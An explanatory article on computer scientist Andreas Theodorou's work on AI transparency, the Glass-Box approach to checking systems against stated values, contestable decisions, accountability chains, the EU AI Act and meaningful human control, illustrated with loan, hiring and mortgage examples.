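# Andreas Theodorou on accountability, responsible AI and European regulation

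## Who Andreas Theodorou is and the debate the work belongs to

Andreas Theodorou is a computer scientist who works on the transparency, human control and governance of artificial intelligence. Theodorou took a doctorate at the University of Bath in England, spent several years at Umeå University in Sweden, co-founded a company there that helps organisations assess their AI systems, and later held a post at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) in Barcelona. A computer science bibliography, *Andreas Theodorou*, lists at least 37 papers from 2016 to 2026. Most have several authors, so the views in them belong to the co-authors too.

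Theodorou's work developed as the European Union, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) and the IEEE (an engineers' association) were each publishing principles for AI in the late 2010s. The lists are similar. AI should be safe and transparent, it should respect human rights, and somebody should be accountable for it. Few people object to these principles, but a bank or a hospital can find them difficult to follow, since two careful people can read "fair" in incompatible ways and each believe that they have met the standard. Theodorou (2022), in *Responsible AI with Black, White, and Glass Boxes*, a set of slides for a 2020 winter school, blamed missing definitions for "a constant re-writing of similar high-level policy statements" and for loopholes. On this view, governance can begin only once someone has stated what a value means in a given place.

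### From Bath to Umeå, and into industry

The University of Bath awarded Theodorou a doctorate in June 2019. Stephen Payne and Joanna Bryson, a researcher on AI and its ethics, supervised the thesis, *AI Governance Through a Transparency Lens*. It starts from the mental models that people form of any object they use. People form poor models of intelligent machines. Even developers often struggle to follow what their systems do, and some add humanlike cues to deceive users. Theodorou also argues against granting such systems any moral status, whether as agents that can do wrong or as beings that can be wronged.

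The practical part of the thesis includes ABOD3, a tool that shows in real time how a robot is choosing its next action. Theodorou, Bryson and Robert Wortham had people watch a robot, some with the display and some without, and then asked them what the robot was doing. People without the display made up stories, and one thought the robot might be about to throw something into a bucket. In a study of 40 people, the average score for the accuracy of their mental models was 1.86 without ABOD3 and 3.39 with it. In a study of 55, the scores were 1.89 and 3.52. In the smaller study, 65% of those with the display thought the robot was thinking, against 36% of those without it, although Theodorou writes in his summary of the thesis that transparency makes the robots seem less humanlike.

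A later experiment, with Holly Wilson, put people in a virtual car that had to crash into one of two pedestrians. The researchers falsely told one group that a human was driving, and told two other groups that the car drove itself. One of those two groups also learned afterwards which personal characteristics of the pedestrians had decided the choice. Participants blamed the supposed human least, at an average of 2.07, and the car whose choice was explained most, at 3.0. Each of those groups had only 15 to 18 people, so the evidence is weak. It still gives some reason to doubt that transparency alone will lead the public to hold the people behind a machine responsible, because participants who learned more blamed the machine more. Theodorou does not rely much on transparency having that effect. In the slides, it is only a tool for finding out what went wrong, and the goal is responsibility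 and accountability.

Theodorou moved to Umeå before receiving the doctorate. According to *Short CV*, Theodorou was a research engineer there from January 2019, a postdoctoral researcher from that June and a research fellow from April 2021. Virginia Dignum, who leads Umeå's group on responsible AI, mentored Theodorou in the first two posts. Umeå University's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* says the group's purpose is to study the social effects of AI and build tools to reduce the harmful ones. In *Biography*, Theodorou places Bryson in a line that had returned to behaviour-based AI and Dignum in a line of Dutch mathematicians, and describes trying to combine the two schools. Theodorou also joined standards work in these years, including the IEEE's P7001 series on the transparency of autonomous systems.

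The company, VeRAI, came out of the same department. Theodorou, Dignum and Mattias Brännström founded it, and Theodorou was its chief executive from June 2021. Wester (2022), in *Another startup on the AI top list*, describes VeRAI as a consultancy on the ethical, social, legal and organisational sides of AI that was also building an assessment tool. Users would identify the setting a system works in, manage the evidence about it, and receive a score. In January 2022 VeRAI was running an early test with a few industrial and public partners, and Theodorou said the aim was to remove barriers such as cost and lack of expertise. The founder of such a company has a commercial interest in the view that organisations need ethical assessments, though that does not make the view wrong.

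By November 2024 Theodorou was in UPC's computer science department, the affiliation given in Theodorou, Chiou, Lacerda and colleagues (2024), *Variable autonomy for human-robot teaming*, an editorial on robots whose degree of independence can change while they work. Theodorou has since moved to industry, according to an author note from the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln, which lists UPC, Umeå and Bath as earlier positions but names no current employer. The note is for a textbook, Dignum, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2026), *Trustworthy AI*, in which Theodorou and four co-authors set out to distinguish trustworthy AI, responsible AI, ethics and governance. One of the four, Marçal Mora-Cantallops, had earlier coordinated an EU-funded teaching project, also called Trustworthy AI. Theodorou reports in *Research Projects* having worked on that project as co-investigator for Umeå.

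### A refused loan

Most of the argument in this field depends on three words that people use loosely. Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to score loan applications. The model gives a nurse a low score, and the bank refuses the loan.

Responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm, and it falls on the people who build, deploy, use or regulate the system. Before the nurse applies, the developers should check whether the training data reflect old prejudices, and the bank's managers should decide which cases a person will review. Theodorou describes a "chain of responsibility" in which the moral agents are people, "never the machines".

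Accountability applies after the refusal, when someone at the bank has to explain and justify the decision, and face consequences if it was wrong. Theodorou stresses in the winter-school slides that accountability includes putting the matter right, not only punishment. The threat of legal liability also has an effect beforehand, because it gives an organisation a motive to show due diligence through its policy, its decisions and the system itself.

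Transparency means making a system's goals, inputs, progress and unexpected behaviour available to those who need to inspect them. In the nurse's case, that would cover what the model was built to predict (default, perhaps, or profit), which facts about the applicant went into the score, how the model produced the score from them, and whether it did anything unexpected. None of this guarantees a fair decision, and a bank could publish every detail of its model and still have nobody who will answer for the refusal.

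Others distinguish accountability from responsibility differently. TAILOR's *Accountability*, a handbook entry from an EU research project, follows the EU's own guidelines and calls for accountability mechanisms both before and after a system's development, deployment and use. An official who speaks of accountability may therefore mean part of what counts here as responsibility.

Theodorou also borrows a distinction from Dignum, who in 2018 separated ethics in design, ethics by design and ethics for design. Ethics in design concerns the development process. The bank's team lets ethical, legal and social questions shape what it builds, and might drop postcode as an input because it correlates with ethnicity. Ethics by design concerns the system's own behaviour. The scoring program could recognise a borderline case and pass it to a loan officer. Ethics for design concerns the people and institutions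 around the system, and uses codes of conduct, standards and certification to keep developers and users honest. Theodorou denies that machines have any moral agency, so even with ethics by design, the loan officer and the managers remain answerable however well the program behaves.

### The European guidelines and three research projects

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with Dignum among its members. The group's ethics guidelines of 2019 contain seven requirements for trustworthy AI, none of them binding:

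- human agency and oversight: people can make informed choices about a system and step in when they need to
- technical robustness and safety: the system works reliably and withstands errors and attacks
- privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data and controls their quality and who may use them
- transparency: people can trace and understand decisions, and know when they are dealing with a machine
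- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is open to users of all abilities
- societal and environmental well-being: developers consider the effects on society, democracy and the planet
- accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people whom it harms can obtain redress

Organisations are meant to apply these throughout a system's life. To make this practical, the group added an assessment list of 131 questions, and the Commission wanted to know whether real organisations could use it. Theodorou's part in the European work is easiest to see here.

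The interviews that tested the list took place within AI4EU, a project to build a shared European platform where researchers and companies could find AI tools, data and expertise. According to Hansson (2019), in *Responsible AI will take lead in Europe*, the project started with 79 partners from 21 countries and €20 million from the Commission, and was led by the French company Thales. Umeå was to develop methods for bringing ethical concerns into design and for verifying that systems uphold ethical principles. Theodorou was one of 13 interviewers who questioned organisations about the list in the autumn of 2019, coordinated by Dignum and Raja Chatila, and he also worked on self-assessment tools. Theodorou (2022), in *Towards AI Governance*, reported that participants generally liked the guidelines but found the list too long and its terms too abstract, and that every organisation had interpreted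 the principles differently. The interviews came close to testing the complaint about undefined values in practice, but they covered at most 50 organisations, which the organisers drew from those that had already volunteered an interest, so they cannot show how common the problem is.

AI4EU also funded the theoretical work. Andrea Aler Tubella, Theodorou, Frank Dignum and Virginia Dignum acknowledged EU grant 825619 in their 2019 paper on the Glass-Box approach, a method for checking a system's inputs and outputs against stated values. The same grant number appears on the title page of Cortés and Scantamburlo (2021), *Ethical Observatory Report*, an official AI4EU deliverable. The observatory published articles and ran working groups on the social side of AI. Atia Cortés and Teresa Scantamburlo coordinated it with four colleagues, who did not include Theodorou.

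*Periodic Reporting for period 2*, AI4EU's entry in the EU research database CORDIS, lists 89 assets in the platform's catalogue, eight industrial pilots and a value-based method for designing AI. The European Commission now presents a successor, AI-on-Demand, and says that until recently Europe's researchers had no widely used common gateway for sharing tools and data, which implies that AI4EU's platform had not become one.

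The evidence that Theodorou had a personal role in the other two projects is weak or absent. HumanE-AI-Net began in September 2020 as a network of research centres under Paul Lukowicz of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. CORDIS's *Making artificial intelligence human-centric* describes its aim as AI that can "understand" people, adapt to complex surroundings and strengthen human abilities without overriding human autonomy. Umeå University led the network's work on ethical and responsible AI, but the senior researchers it named were Helena Lindgren and the two Dignums. Theodorou lists a micro-project on narratives about AI, and HumanE-AI-Net ran micro-projects. But the grant number on that entry is 761758, and HumanE-AI-Net's is 952026, so the connection is a guess.

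TAILOR ran from September 2020 to August 2024. Linköping University's *TAILOR* describes a project of 54 full partners, coordinated by Linköping, that sought scientific foundations for trustworthy AI by combining machine learning, optimisation and reasoning. No evidence has been found that Theodorou had a personal role in it. Siebert wrote *Accountability and Reproducibility*, the handbook chapter closest to Theodorou's interests. TAILOR is part of the context for Theodorou's work, but its findings are not evidence of Theodorou's views.

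### From guidelines to law

In 2024 the EU went beyond voluntary guidelines and adopted the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Eke, Wakunuma and colleagues, in *African Perspectives of Trustworthy AI*, call it the world's first comprehensive legal framework on AI. The Act sorts systems mainly by their use and how much harm that use could do. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. It classes other uses as high-risk, including hiring, education, policing and scoring people's creditworthiness, so the nurse's bank would be in this category. High-risk systems are lawful, but their providers must manage risks, govern their data, keep documentation and design for human oversight, and the organisations that use them also have duties. Lighter rules require disclosure, for example that a customer is talking to a chatbot or that a video is a deepfake. Most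 remaining systems, such as spam filters, face few or no new duties. General-purpose models, which can serve many uses, have separate rules, and these are stricter for models that pose systemic risks.

How far ethics drove this process is open to dispute. *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation* analyses documents from the European Parliament, the expert group and the Commission, and concludes that competition was the primary value. Businesses in the AI4EU interviews also feared for their competitiveness, and preferred soft regulation for that reason.

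Theodorou and his co-authors take three positions in this debate. First, values must become checkable requirements. A bank that promises fairness, for example, has to state which measure of fairness it means and then test for it. Second, people must remain answerable for what AI systems do, and they need enough control over those systems for that to be reasonable. Third, both demands need binding rules and standards, because a company can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive. Theodorou has said that legislation gives standards their "teeth".

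## Turning ethical principles into requirements that can be checked

Larsson (2021), in *AI in the EU*, cites a 2019 count by Anna Jobin and colleagues, who found at least 84 sets of AI principles, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Transparency featured in 73 of the 84. Jobin's team found that the documents converged on five principles (transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy) but differed on what the principles meant, whom they concerned and how to carry them out.

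Theodorou and Virginia Dignum saw this as a reason to stop writing principles. In a short comment article, *Towards ethical and socio-legal governance in AI* (2020), they called for concrete policies that fit existing moral, legal and cultural values. In the winter-school talk, Theodorou first complains that the term "AI" itself is undefined. Without an agreed definition, a company can escape a policy by denying that its product is AI. Auditors also cannot test whether a system meets a requirement like "the system shall be fair" if "fair" is undefined. Worse, a company accused of unfairness can then choose a definition that its system happens to satisfy.

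Larsson agrees that the guidelines are "rich in principled positions but poor in procedural arrangements", but thinks this may be a matter of maturity. Legislators need time to balance competing interests, researchers need time to learn how a fast-moving technology affects people, and guidelines give some direction in the meantime. On this account, principles have to come before procedures. Larsson also takes seriously the less generous explanation that companies promote unenforceable ethics to avoid binding law, in which case they will resist procedures as well.

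The EU's binding AI Act followed the expert group's guidelines, which gives Larsson some support. The sequence does not prove that the law needed the guidelines, but it is some evidence that they were not a waste of time. Both sides want procedures, so they disagree less than they seem to. They differ more over whether anyone can reduce fairness to a calculation. Theodorou and three colleagues had proposed roughly that in 2019.

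### From a value to a test

Many AI systems are black boxes, meaning that outsiders cannot see or follow how inputs become outputs. Opening the box may be technically difficult or may expose trade secrets or private data. In *Governance by Glass-Box*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) point out that people and companies are often opaque too, and that society manages them with audits, contracts and monitoring. Their Glass-Box approach therefore sets explicit rules for which inputs and outputs are allowed, without examining the system's internal workings.

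The work begins with an interpretation stage. A value such as privacy is too abstract to test, so the people involved agree on a norm, a concrete rule that they take to express the value in that setting. They then turn the norm into requirements on inputs and outputs. The link between norm and value has the form "X counts as Y in context C", which the method borrows from the philosopher John Searle and from earlier work in logic. For a bank that lends money for houses, one such statement might be:

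> Disclosing only what the tax agency already holds (X) counts as respecting the customer's privacy (Y) in a mortgage application (C).

The context matters because the same disclosure to an employer might violate privacy. Once the norm is in place, the bank can require its software to accept no other personal data. A "for the sake of" relation runs in the opposite direction. The bank blocks the other data for the sake of the norm, and keeps to the norm for the sake of privacy. Anyone who doubts a technical check can trace it back to the value and dispute the link. Theodorou says a logic with a counts-as operator is enough to encode all this, and that a computer can check the result in reasonable time.

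In the observation stage, someone tests the system against the requirements by formal proof, by simulation or by monitoring it in use. The checks have to be practical to run, and for some norms they are not. For example, a bank can easily train a neural network on its past decisions so that it tends to follow precedent, but it is much harder to check that no decision differs from similar cases by more than a set percentage. When the system breaks a requirement, the operator can block the decision or flag it. The results may also show that the interpretation was poor, in which case people revise the norms and start again.

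### The mortgage

Aler Tubella and colleagues apply the method to software that decides on mortgages. A decision could be fair between the bank and the customer, between one customer and another, or over time, so that the bank does not change its policy without warning.

For fairness between bank and customer, they suggest two norms. The bank should lend if the loan is below 70% of the property's execution value, roughly what a forced sale would raise, because it could recover its money. It should also lend if the monthly payments are below 30% of the customer's expected income, because the customer can afford them. The bank may still lend if the payments exceed 30%, for instance to someone rich enough to have plenty left over.

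Fairness between customers means that similar people get the same decision. The suggested criteria for similarity are the same five-year age bracket, incomes within $100 a month of each other and loans within $5,000. These criteria conflict with the 30% norm. Suppose, with invented figures, that several customers of the same age want the same loan, with payments of $900 a month. The payments are 29.8% of income for a customer who earns $3,020 a month, so the bank must lend. They are 30.2% for one who earns $2,980, so the bank may refuse. But the two incomes differ by only $40, so the bank has to lend to both. A customer on $2,900 is similar to the one on $2,980, another on $2,820 is similar to that one, and with enough applicants the bank can never refuse anybody. Aler Tubella and colleagues do not discuss this conflict, but they warn that the choice of criteria can introduce bias. For example,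 if the bank looks at expected income over ten years instead of one, it favours people with permanent jobs.

Privacy complicates matters further. A couple expecting a child may plan to work part-time, which would cut their income by a quarter. If they now earn $3,600 a month, payments of $900 would rise from 25% of their income to 33%. Under the tax-agency norm, they don't have to tell the bank about this plan. The paper presents this as a possible compromise that others may reject. A customer who wants more privacy could look for a bank that asks for less information and lends more cautiously.

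The clearest failure involves the interest rate. Suppose the bank may never charge more than 1.5 times the central bank's rate. When that rate is 4%, the cap is 6%, which leaves two percentage points for costs, risk and profit. At 1%, the cap is 1.5% and the margin is half a point. At zero, the cap is also zero, and the bank must lend without interest or stop lending. A cap of the central bank's rate plus two points would still work at zero, but Aler Tubella and colleagues think it may be too loose to guarantee much fairness. Comparing every decision with every earlier one would apply fairness more literally, but 10,000 decisions would require about 50 million comparisons. The multiplier made sense only while interest rates were normal, but nobody had written that condition into the context C, so a monitor would have kept enforcing the cap.

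### Hiring women and men at the same rate

Theodorou's example in the talk is recruitment software. The value is fairness and the norm is equal opportunity. One requirement keeps the candidate's gender out of the input. The other applies to the output, and someone checks it after every N decisions:

P(job | female) = P(job | male)

In words, the proportion of women who get a job must equal the proportion of men who do.

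In an invented example, N is 100, with 41 women and 59 men. Because 41 and 59 have no common factor, the two proportions can be exactly equal only if the employer hires nobody or everybody, so the test needs a tolerance. If the employer allows a gap of five percentage points, even a system that gave every candidate the same 20% chance of being hired would fail about half the time, because chance alone produces gaps with a standard deviation of about eight points in a group this small. With 10,000 candidates in the same proportions, the standard deviation falls to 0.8 points and false alarms almost disappear, but the employer may treat women unfairly for 10,000 decisions before anyone notices. Whoever sets N and the tolerance therefore decides how many false alarms and how much undetected unfairness to accept.

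Keeping gender out of the input may not stop a hiring system from discriminating against women. A CV still shows career breaks, part-time work and perhaps membership of a women's football team, and a model trained on past hiring can learn to score candidates lower for these. The system would pass the input check. The output check might catch the problem, but only if the employer records each candidate's gender for monitoring while keeping it out of the system.

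Equal hiring rates, usually called demographic parity, are also only one interpretation of fairness. Aler Tubella and colleagues mention another, equal odds, which compares women and men who are equally qualified. In a second invented case, 50 women and 50 men apply, and 10 of the women and 20 of the men are qualified. The employer hires only qualified people.

| People hired | Share of all women / all men | Share of qualified women / qualified men | Demographic parity | Equal odds |
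|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 women, 10 men | 20% / 20% | 100% / 50% | Pass | Fail |
| 5 women, 10 men | 10% / 20% | 50% / 50% | Fail | Pass |

No one can determine by calculation which verdict is right. Equal odds may appeal to an employer that trusts its own measure of who is qualified. But if its managers have underrated women for years, that measure will be biased against women, and so will the test that relies on it.

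### What staying inside the box guarantees

Aler Tubella and colleagues write in their abstract that if inputs and outputs stay within the box, "we can guarantee that the system adheres to the value". They are more careful in the body of the paper, where they write that "we may say" the system adheres to the value in a specific context, and that meeting the requirements only approximates compliance with the value.

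The method can establish only that a system met certain requirements in the cases someone checked. Whether that makes the system fair depends on the norms, and norms have gaps. A bank could obey both the 70% and the 30% norm while charging one ethnic group higher interest, since neither norm covers interest rates. An employer could equalise hiring rates by choosing the best men and picking women at random. The method does produce a precise statement of what the organisation means by fairness, which critics can challenge more easily than a bare claim that the system is fair.

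Larsson objects more fundamentally that deciding what is fair is "not necessarily a calculable task", because societies settle it partly through public deliberation and through legal institutions that took centuries to build. The Glass-Box approach can accommodate this if the deliberation happens in the interpretation stage. Aler Tubella and colleagues ask organisations to involve all stakeholders and to document who took part, but give no rule for what happens when stakeholders disagree.

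### When somebody contests a decision

A test over thousands of decisions does little to show the nurse whether the bank broke a rule when it refused the loan. EU data protection law gives people a right to contest decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) argue in *Contestable Black Boxes* that an explanation is not enough to contest a decision. The nurse might learn that a short employment history lowered the score and still not know whether the bank was allowed to use that history.

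They propose that an organisation write a "compliance contract" in advance, a formal specification of the rules that its system must obey. A complaint then triggers a check of the disputed decision against the contract. Their example is Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. Lufthansa at first responded that the algorithm had acted autonomously. The German competition authority cleared the airline, but said that the use of an algorithm had not affected its decision.

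To build a contract for such a system, developers and lawyers would first list the laws that apply, then turn phrases like "comparable to previous years' prices" into tests. The tests would require the airline to sell out its cheaper tiers of seats before opening more expensive ones, and to keep prices in each tier within 30% of that tier's average for the same route and day over the previous five years. Programmers would write the tests in a formal language, and staff from across the company would negotiate over the result. The airline would also have to record its prices, when each tier sold out, and which version of the algorithm was running, because nobody could reconstruct a pricing decision later without these records.

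This gives the company a lot of power. Its staff write the rules, and users and regulators join in "where possible". If a regulator accepts the contract, proof that the system followed it is enough to dismiss a complaint, so a passenger with a good argument that the rule itself is unfair would lose. The 30% margin is an uncomfortable example because it matches the largest fare rise reported, though the two percentages have different baselines. Aler Tubella and colleagues also suggest that, to save money, a company might check only the decisions that people contest and accept sanctions for any violations. But many people never learn that a system has wronged them, so their cases would go unchecked.

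Theodorou returned to the subject with another group in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a formal dialogue between a person and an artificial agent. The dialogue is based on formal argumentation, a branch of logic for working out which arguments hold up against the objections to them. The nurse might object that the bank had left out pay for night shifts, and the bank's system would have to answer the objection or accept it. This could be fairer to the nurse than a check against rules that the bank wrote. The dialogue remains a proposal, and the paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas.

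Logic will not meet every need. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), people subject to algorithmic decisions asked for cooperation in making sense of them, support in contesting them and responsibility to be properly attributed. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors to design an interface that counsellors could use to challenge a system for detecting welfare fraud. The researchers note that empirical research on how to build contestable systems is still scarce.

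### Real systems and general-purpose models

The two papers on checking black boxes give worked examples but do not test the method on a system in use. In 2019 the researchers left technical implementations to future work, and in 2020 they called for real-world implementations. A company may have used the method without publishing the results, but there is little reason to expect this, given the state of the wider field. Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* that practical frameworks for trustworthy AI were "far from common practice".

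Checkable requirements are even harder to write for large language models. Mortgage software takes in a form and returns a decision and perhaps an interest rate, so a bank can list what to check. A general-purpose model can take in and produce almost any text. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, argue that nobody can list all the possible uses and outputs of such a model. If they are right, no finite list of requirements can cover the model as a whole.

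A box around a single use of a language model is still possible. A bank that has a model read loan applications can restrict the data the model receives and test the resulting decisions just as before. The hiring test works as well on a language model as on a simple formula. It would not catch a misleading sentence in a letter where the model explains a refusal, because such a sentence does not appear in any numerical field.

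In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) tries to get around this by changing the system itself. Despite its name, Leonelli's "Glassbox Framework" is a separate idea from Theodorou's. A language model extracts facts such as income and residency from a benefits application and passes them to a Bayesian network, a map of variables and the probabilities that link them, which experts drew up beforehand. The network does the reasoning, so an applicant can challenge a particular link in it. Leonelli considers a decision contestable only if the affected person can examine the reasoning behind it, so checking inputs and outputs alone would not be enough. But the design depends on reliably translating ordinary language into the network's variables, which is an unsolved problem.

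### Alignment as a continuing process

The 2019 paper already allowed for revising norms after observation. Theodorou's later work with researchers at Bath makes revision central. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed research on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values. Their search of the Scopus database, which ran up to November 2023, returned 734 papers. After screening these and adding others from bibliographies, they analysed the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of 172 papers, and then 85 papers in full. One person labelled the passages, and the team grouped the labels into six themes:

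- the motives for alignment research and the approaches to it
- the challenges, such as expressing priorities and choosing an ethical theory
- values themselves, and how they change with context
- how humans and machines learn and reason about values
- how humans and machines work together
- how developers design and test aligned systems

McKinlay and colleagues conclude that alignment is a continuing process in which people identify values, put them into practice and then recalibrate. Values can shift within minutes, as when a care robot leaves a patient's room and meets a relative, or over centuries, as when societies stopped seeing duels as the proper way to defend honour. A system that is aligned at launch will therefore not stay aligned. The mortgage cap, to take a small example, failed when interest rates changed and the software was not updated.

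The review also found that researchers had neglected recalibration, and that most tested their methods with simulations or theoretical proofs. Only two studies had people explore or interact with a system to assess its alignment. The same criticism applies to the Glass-Box approach.

The review has several weaknesses. A single coder's judgement shaped the themes, all the papers were in English, and the selection for full analysis favoured technical implementation over governance. The search ended before most research on aligning large language models appeared. McKinlay and colleagues say this newer work is consistent with their themes, though they did not review it systematically. They also do not specify how often an organisation should reassess a system. A bank or an employer would have to decide this before putting the review's findings into practice.

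## Who must answer for an AI system and who can control it

When a check shows that the bank's loan model has broken one of its requirements, Theodorou holds that people or organisations must answer for it, never the model. The winter-school slides reproduce five principles of robotics from the EPSRC, a British research funder. Under these principles, humans are the responsible agents, robots are products, and every robot should have a person who is legally responsible for it. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021), which Theodorou co-wrote, applies this view to the law. It argues that AI systems cannot be legal persons, and that accountability belongs with the people and organisations that benefit from developing, deploying or using them.

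Other scholars worry that existing law and moral rules leave an accountability gap, because it is unclear who answers when an autonomous system does something that nobody chose. Making the system a legal person would close this gap formally but not in practice. Accountability influences behaviour because people expect consequences, and a bank's loan model has no money, licence or reputation to lose. If the model were fined, either the bank would pay or nobody would.

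Software can still help people answer for an AI system's decisions. Methnani and colleagues want systems that link each decision to the people behind it and can give reasons within a stated moral framework. The loan model could record which manager approved its cut-off score, but the manager would still have to defend it.

### The chain of responsibility

Theodorou and his co-authors describe a chain that runs from researchers through developers, deployers and users to policymakers. In the nurse's case, it would include the researchers who published the scoring technique, the developers who chose the training data, the managers who deployed the model, the loan officer who relied on the score, and the officials who wrote the lending rules.

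Digital Futures' *Digital Trust and Security Guest Seminar* (2022) summarises a talk at Manchester in which Theodorou objected that most schemes for human oversight place responsibility only on the end-user, and not on developers and deployers. If a bank uses a model for lending decisions, for example, the end-user is the loan officer, who may have had no say in buying the model and no power to overrule it.

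In a long chain, everyone can point to somebody else. Methnani and colleagues include anyone who influences the technology or is influenced by it, which would seem to include the nurse. They don't say how to divide responsibility among so many people. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, offer a rule that would help: a person's responsibility should match that person's ability and authority to control the system. Under this rule, a loan officer who cannot change a score would carry little responsibility for it, and a good deal would fall to the manager who removed the override.

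It also matters who can demand an answer. Methnani and colleagues take five types of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Type | Who enforces it | In the nurse's case |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Civil and administrative courts | The nurse sues the bank for discrimination |
| Professional | Professional bodies, through codes of conduct and good practice | An engineers' association disciplines a member who skipped the tests |
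| Political | Elected representatives | A parliamentary committee questions the minister in charge of banking |
| Administrative | Auditing offices and other independent supervisors | A supervisor inspects the bank's lending records |
| Social | The public and non-governmental organisations | A campaign group urges customers to leave the bank |

These types differ a lot in strength. The public cannot impose direct sanctions, although the fear of a boycott leads some companies to regulate themselves. Professional accountability is weak in software because in most countries developers don't need a licence, so professional bodies have none to withdraw. Methnani and colleagues suggest professional certification, partly because people need to know their responsibilities before they can act on them.

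### What transparency contributes

These enforcers can do little without evidence. An auditor who wants to know why the bank refused the nurse needs the model's inputs and version number, and probably also the minutes of the meeting where managers set the cut-off. Theodorou therefore treats transparency as a means to accountability. Methnani and colleagues compare an open algorithm to a peephole if the decisions and interests of the people around it stay hidden. Theodorou accepts that some of the best-performing methods are black boxes, and concludes that organisations must keep a record of all decisions, from policy through to use.

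There is fair evidence that the ABOD3 display helps people understand a robot. In both robot studies, it made observers' mental models more accurate by roughly 0.9 of a standard deviation, a large gain. *Improving robot transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) drew on an online experiment with a video of the robot and on people who watched it directly, so the effect does not depend on one setting. Results were less consistent on the simpler question of whether people understood the robot's objective. The share who did rose from 50% to 89% in the larger study but only from 68% to 74% in the smaller one. Wortham's doctoral thesis, *Using other minds*, found that a spoken account of the robot's internal state also helped.

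Understanding a robot better does not necessarily make people trust it more or find it more useful. Wortham and Theodorou examined the literature on this relationship in *Robot transparency, trust and utility* and found it complex. The robot scores also measure only how well observers understood the machine, so they are no direct evidence that a display helps anyone work out which person was at fault.

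*Slam the Brakes* (Wilson and Theodorou, 2019) used the virtual car to address the question of fault more directly. Participants blamed the car that explained its choice more than the supposed human driver. This result is hard to interpret because the group that believed a machine was driving was also the only one told that the victim had been chosen by social value. A 2018 conference abstract on the simulator, *Perceptions of moral dilemmas in a virtual reality car simulation*, lists the criteria as occupation, body size and gender. Participants found this way of choosing distressing, and most would have preferred a random choice.

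The fairer test of transparency compares the self-driving car that gave an explanation with the one that did not. Theodorou's slides place blame for the unexplained car in the middle, but they do not list blame among the statistically significant differences between the two cars. Theodorou suspects that participants reacted to the use of social value. If so, they were objecting to a bad policy, which transparency is meant to expose. The reported scores cover only the driver or the car, so they do not show whether participants also blamed the car's programmers.

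The slides give the human driver an average moral culpability score of 3.37 in one table and 2.07 in another, apparently for the same 16 people. The lower figure matches the driver's blame score, so it may be a copying error. But the 2018 abstract makes clear that participants considered the self-driving car significantly less culpable than the human. They seem to have blamed the car without thinking of it as a moral agent, which fits Theodorou's position better than the blame scores alone would suggest.

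The groups were too small for any of these results to carry much weight. In a survey of 420 people on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, 56% did not hold an autonomous vehicle responsible for a crash, while 42% did not hold a human driver responsible, which is the opposite of the pattern for blame. Surveys of blame also cannot determine who should answer for an AI system.

### Why a human in the loop is not enough

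The usual way to keep people answerable for an AI system is to give a person a role in its operation. A human in the loop takes part in every decision, as when a loan officer signs off each score, while a human on the loop supervises and steps in when something looks wrong. The EU ethics guidelines mention both arrangements, and the AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems.

Methnani and colleagues think either arrangement can fail even when the human is present and doing the job as described. A person who must approve everything slows the system down, and may have too little information or too few options to influence it. For example, an officer with 200 scores to sign before lunch will probably sign them all without examining each one. A supervisor on the loop must track both the system and its surroundings, which becomes harder as the number of machines grows. Supervisors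 also rarely intervene if they trust the system too much, and intervene too often if they trust it too little.

Removing the human is sometimes right. For example, a car that brakes before its driver could react prevents crashes. But people who no longer do a task lose the skill and awareness they would need to take over when the machine fails, and an automatic system can keep repeating the biases in its training data.

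Methnani and colleagues therefore adopt a stricter standard, meaningful human control, which comes from debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions. The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explain this with a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not humidity. A loan model that tracked the right reasons would change its score if the nurse's ability to repay changed, but not if the nurse moved to a different postcode with the same income and rent.

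The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or interacts with the system to have a proper technical and moral understanding of it and its possible effects. Methnani and colleagues add that this person must know of the responsibility and accept it. The loan officer who signs without understanding the score does not qualify. Requiring only one such person is a weak requirement, though, because an engineer at the company that supplied the model might meet it even if nobody at the bank could give the nurse an answer.

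### Handing over control

Methnani and colleagues propose meeting this standard through variable autonomy, in which the machine's independence can change during operation, anywhere from full remote control to full autonomy. Designers have to decide which aspects can change: what the system may do without permission, which tasks it has, or what information it can access. They must also decide whether only the human can shift control or the machine can too.

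*Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) describes a rescue robot that a distant operator drives through a disaster site until the connection becomes poor, when the robot has to carry on alone. Before building it, the team must decide who transfers control of what, to whom, when and why. The team might decide that the robot takes over steering from the operator when the signal drops below a set strength, because a stationary robot is no use. The operator would keep control of lifting rubble, so the robot would wait if it needed to lift something. When the signal returned, the robot would hand back steering with a short account of what had happened, because the operator can't steer it safely without knowing where it has been.

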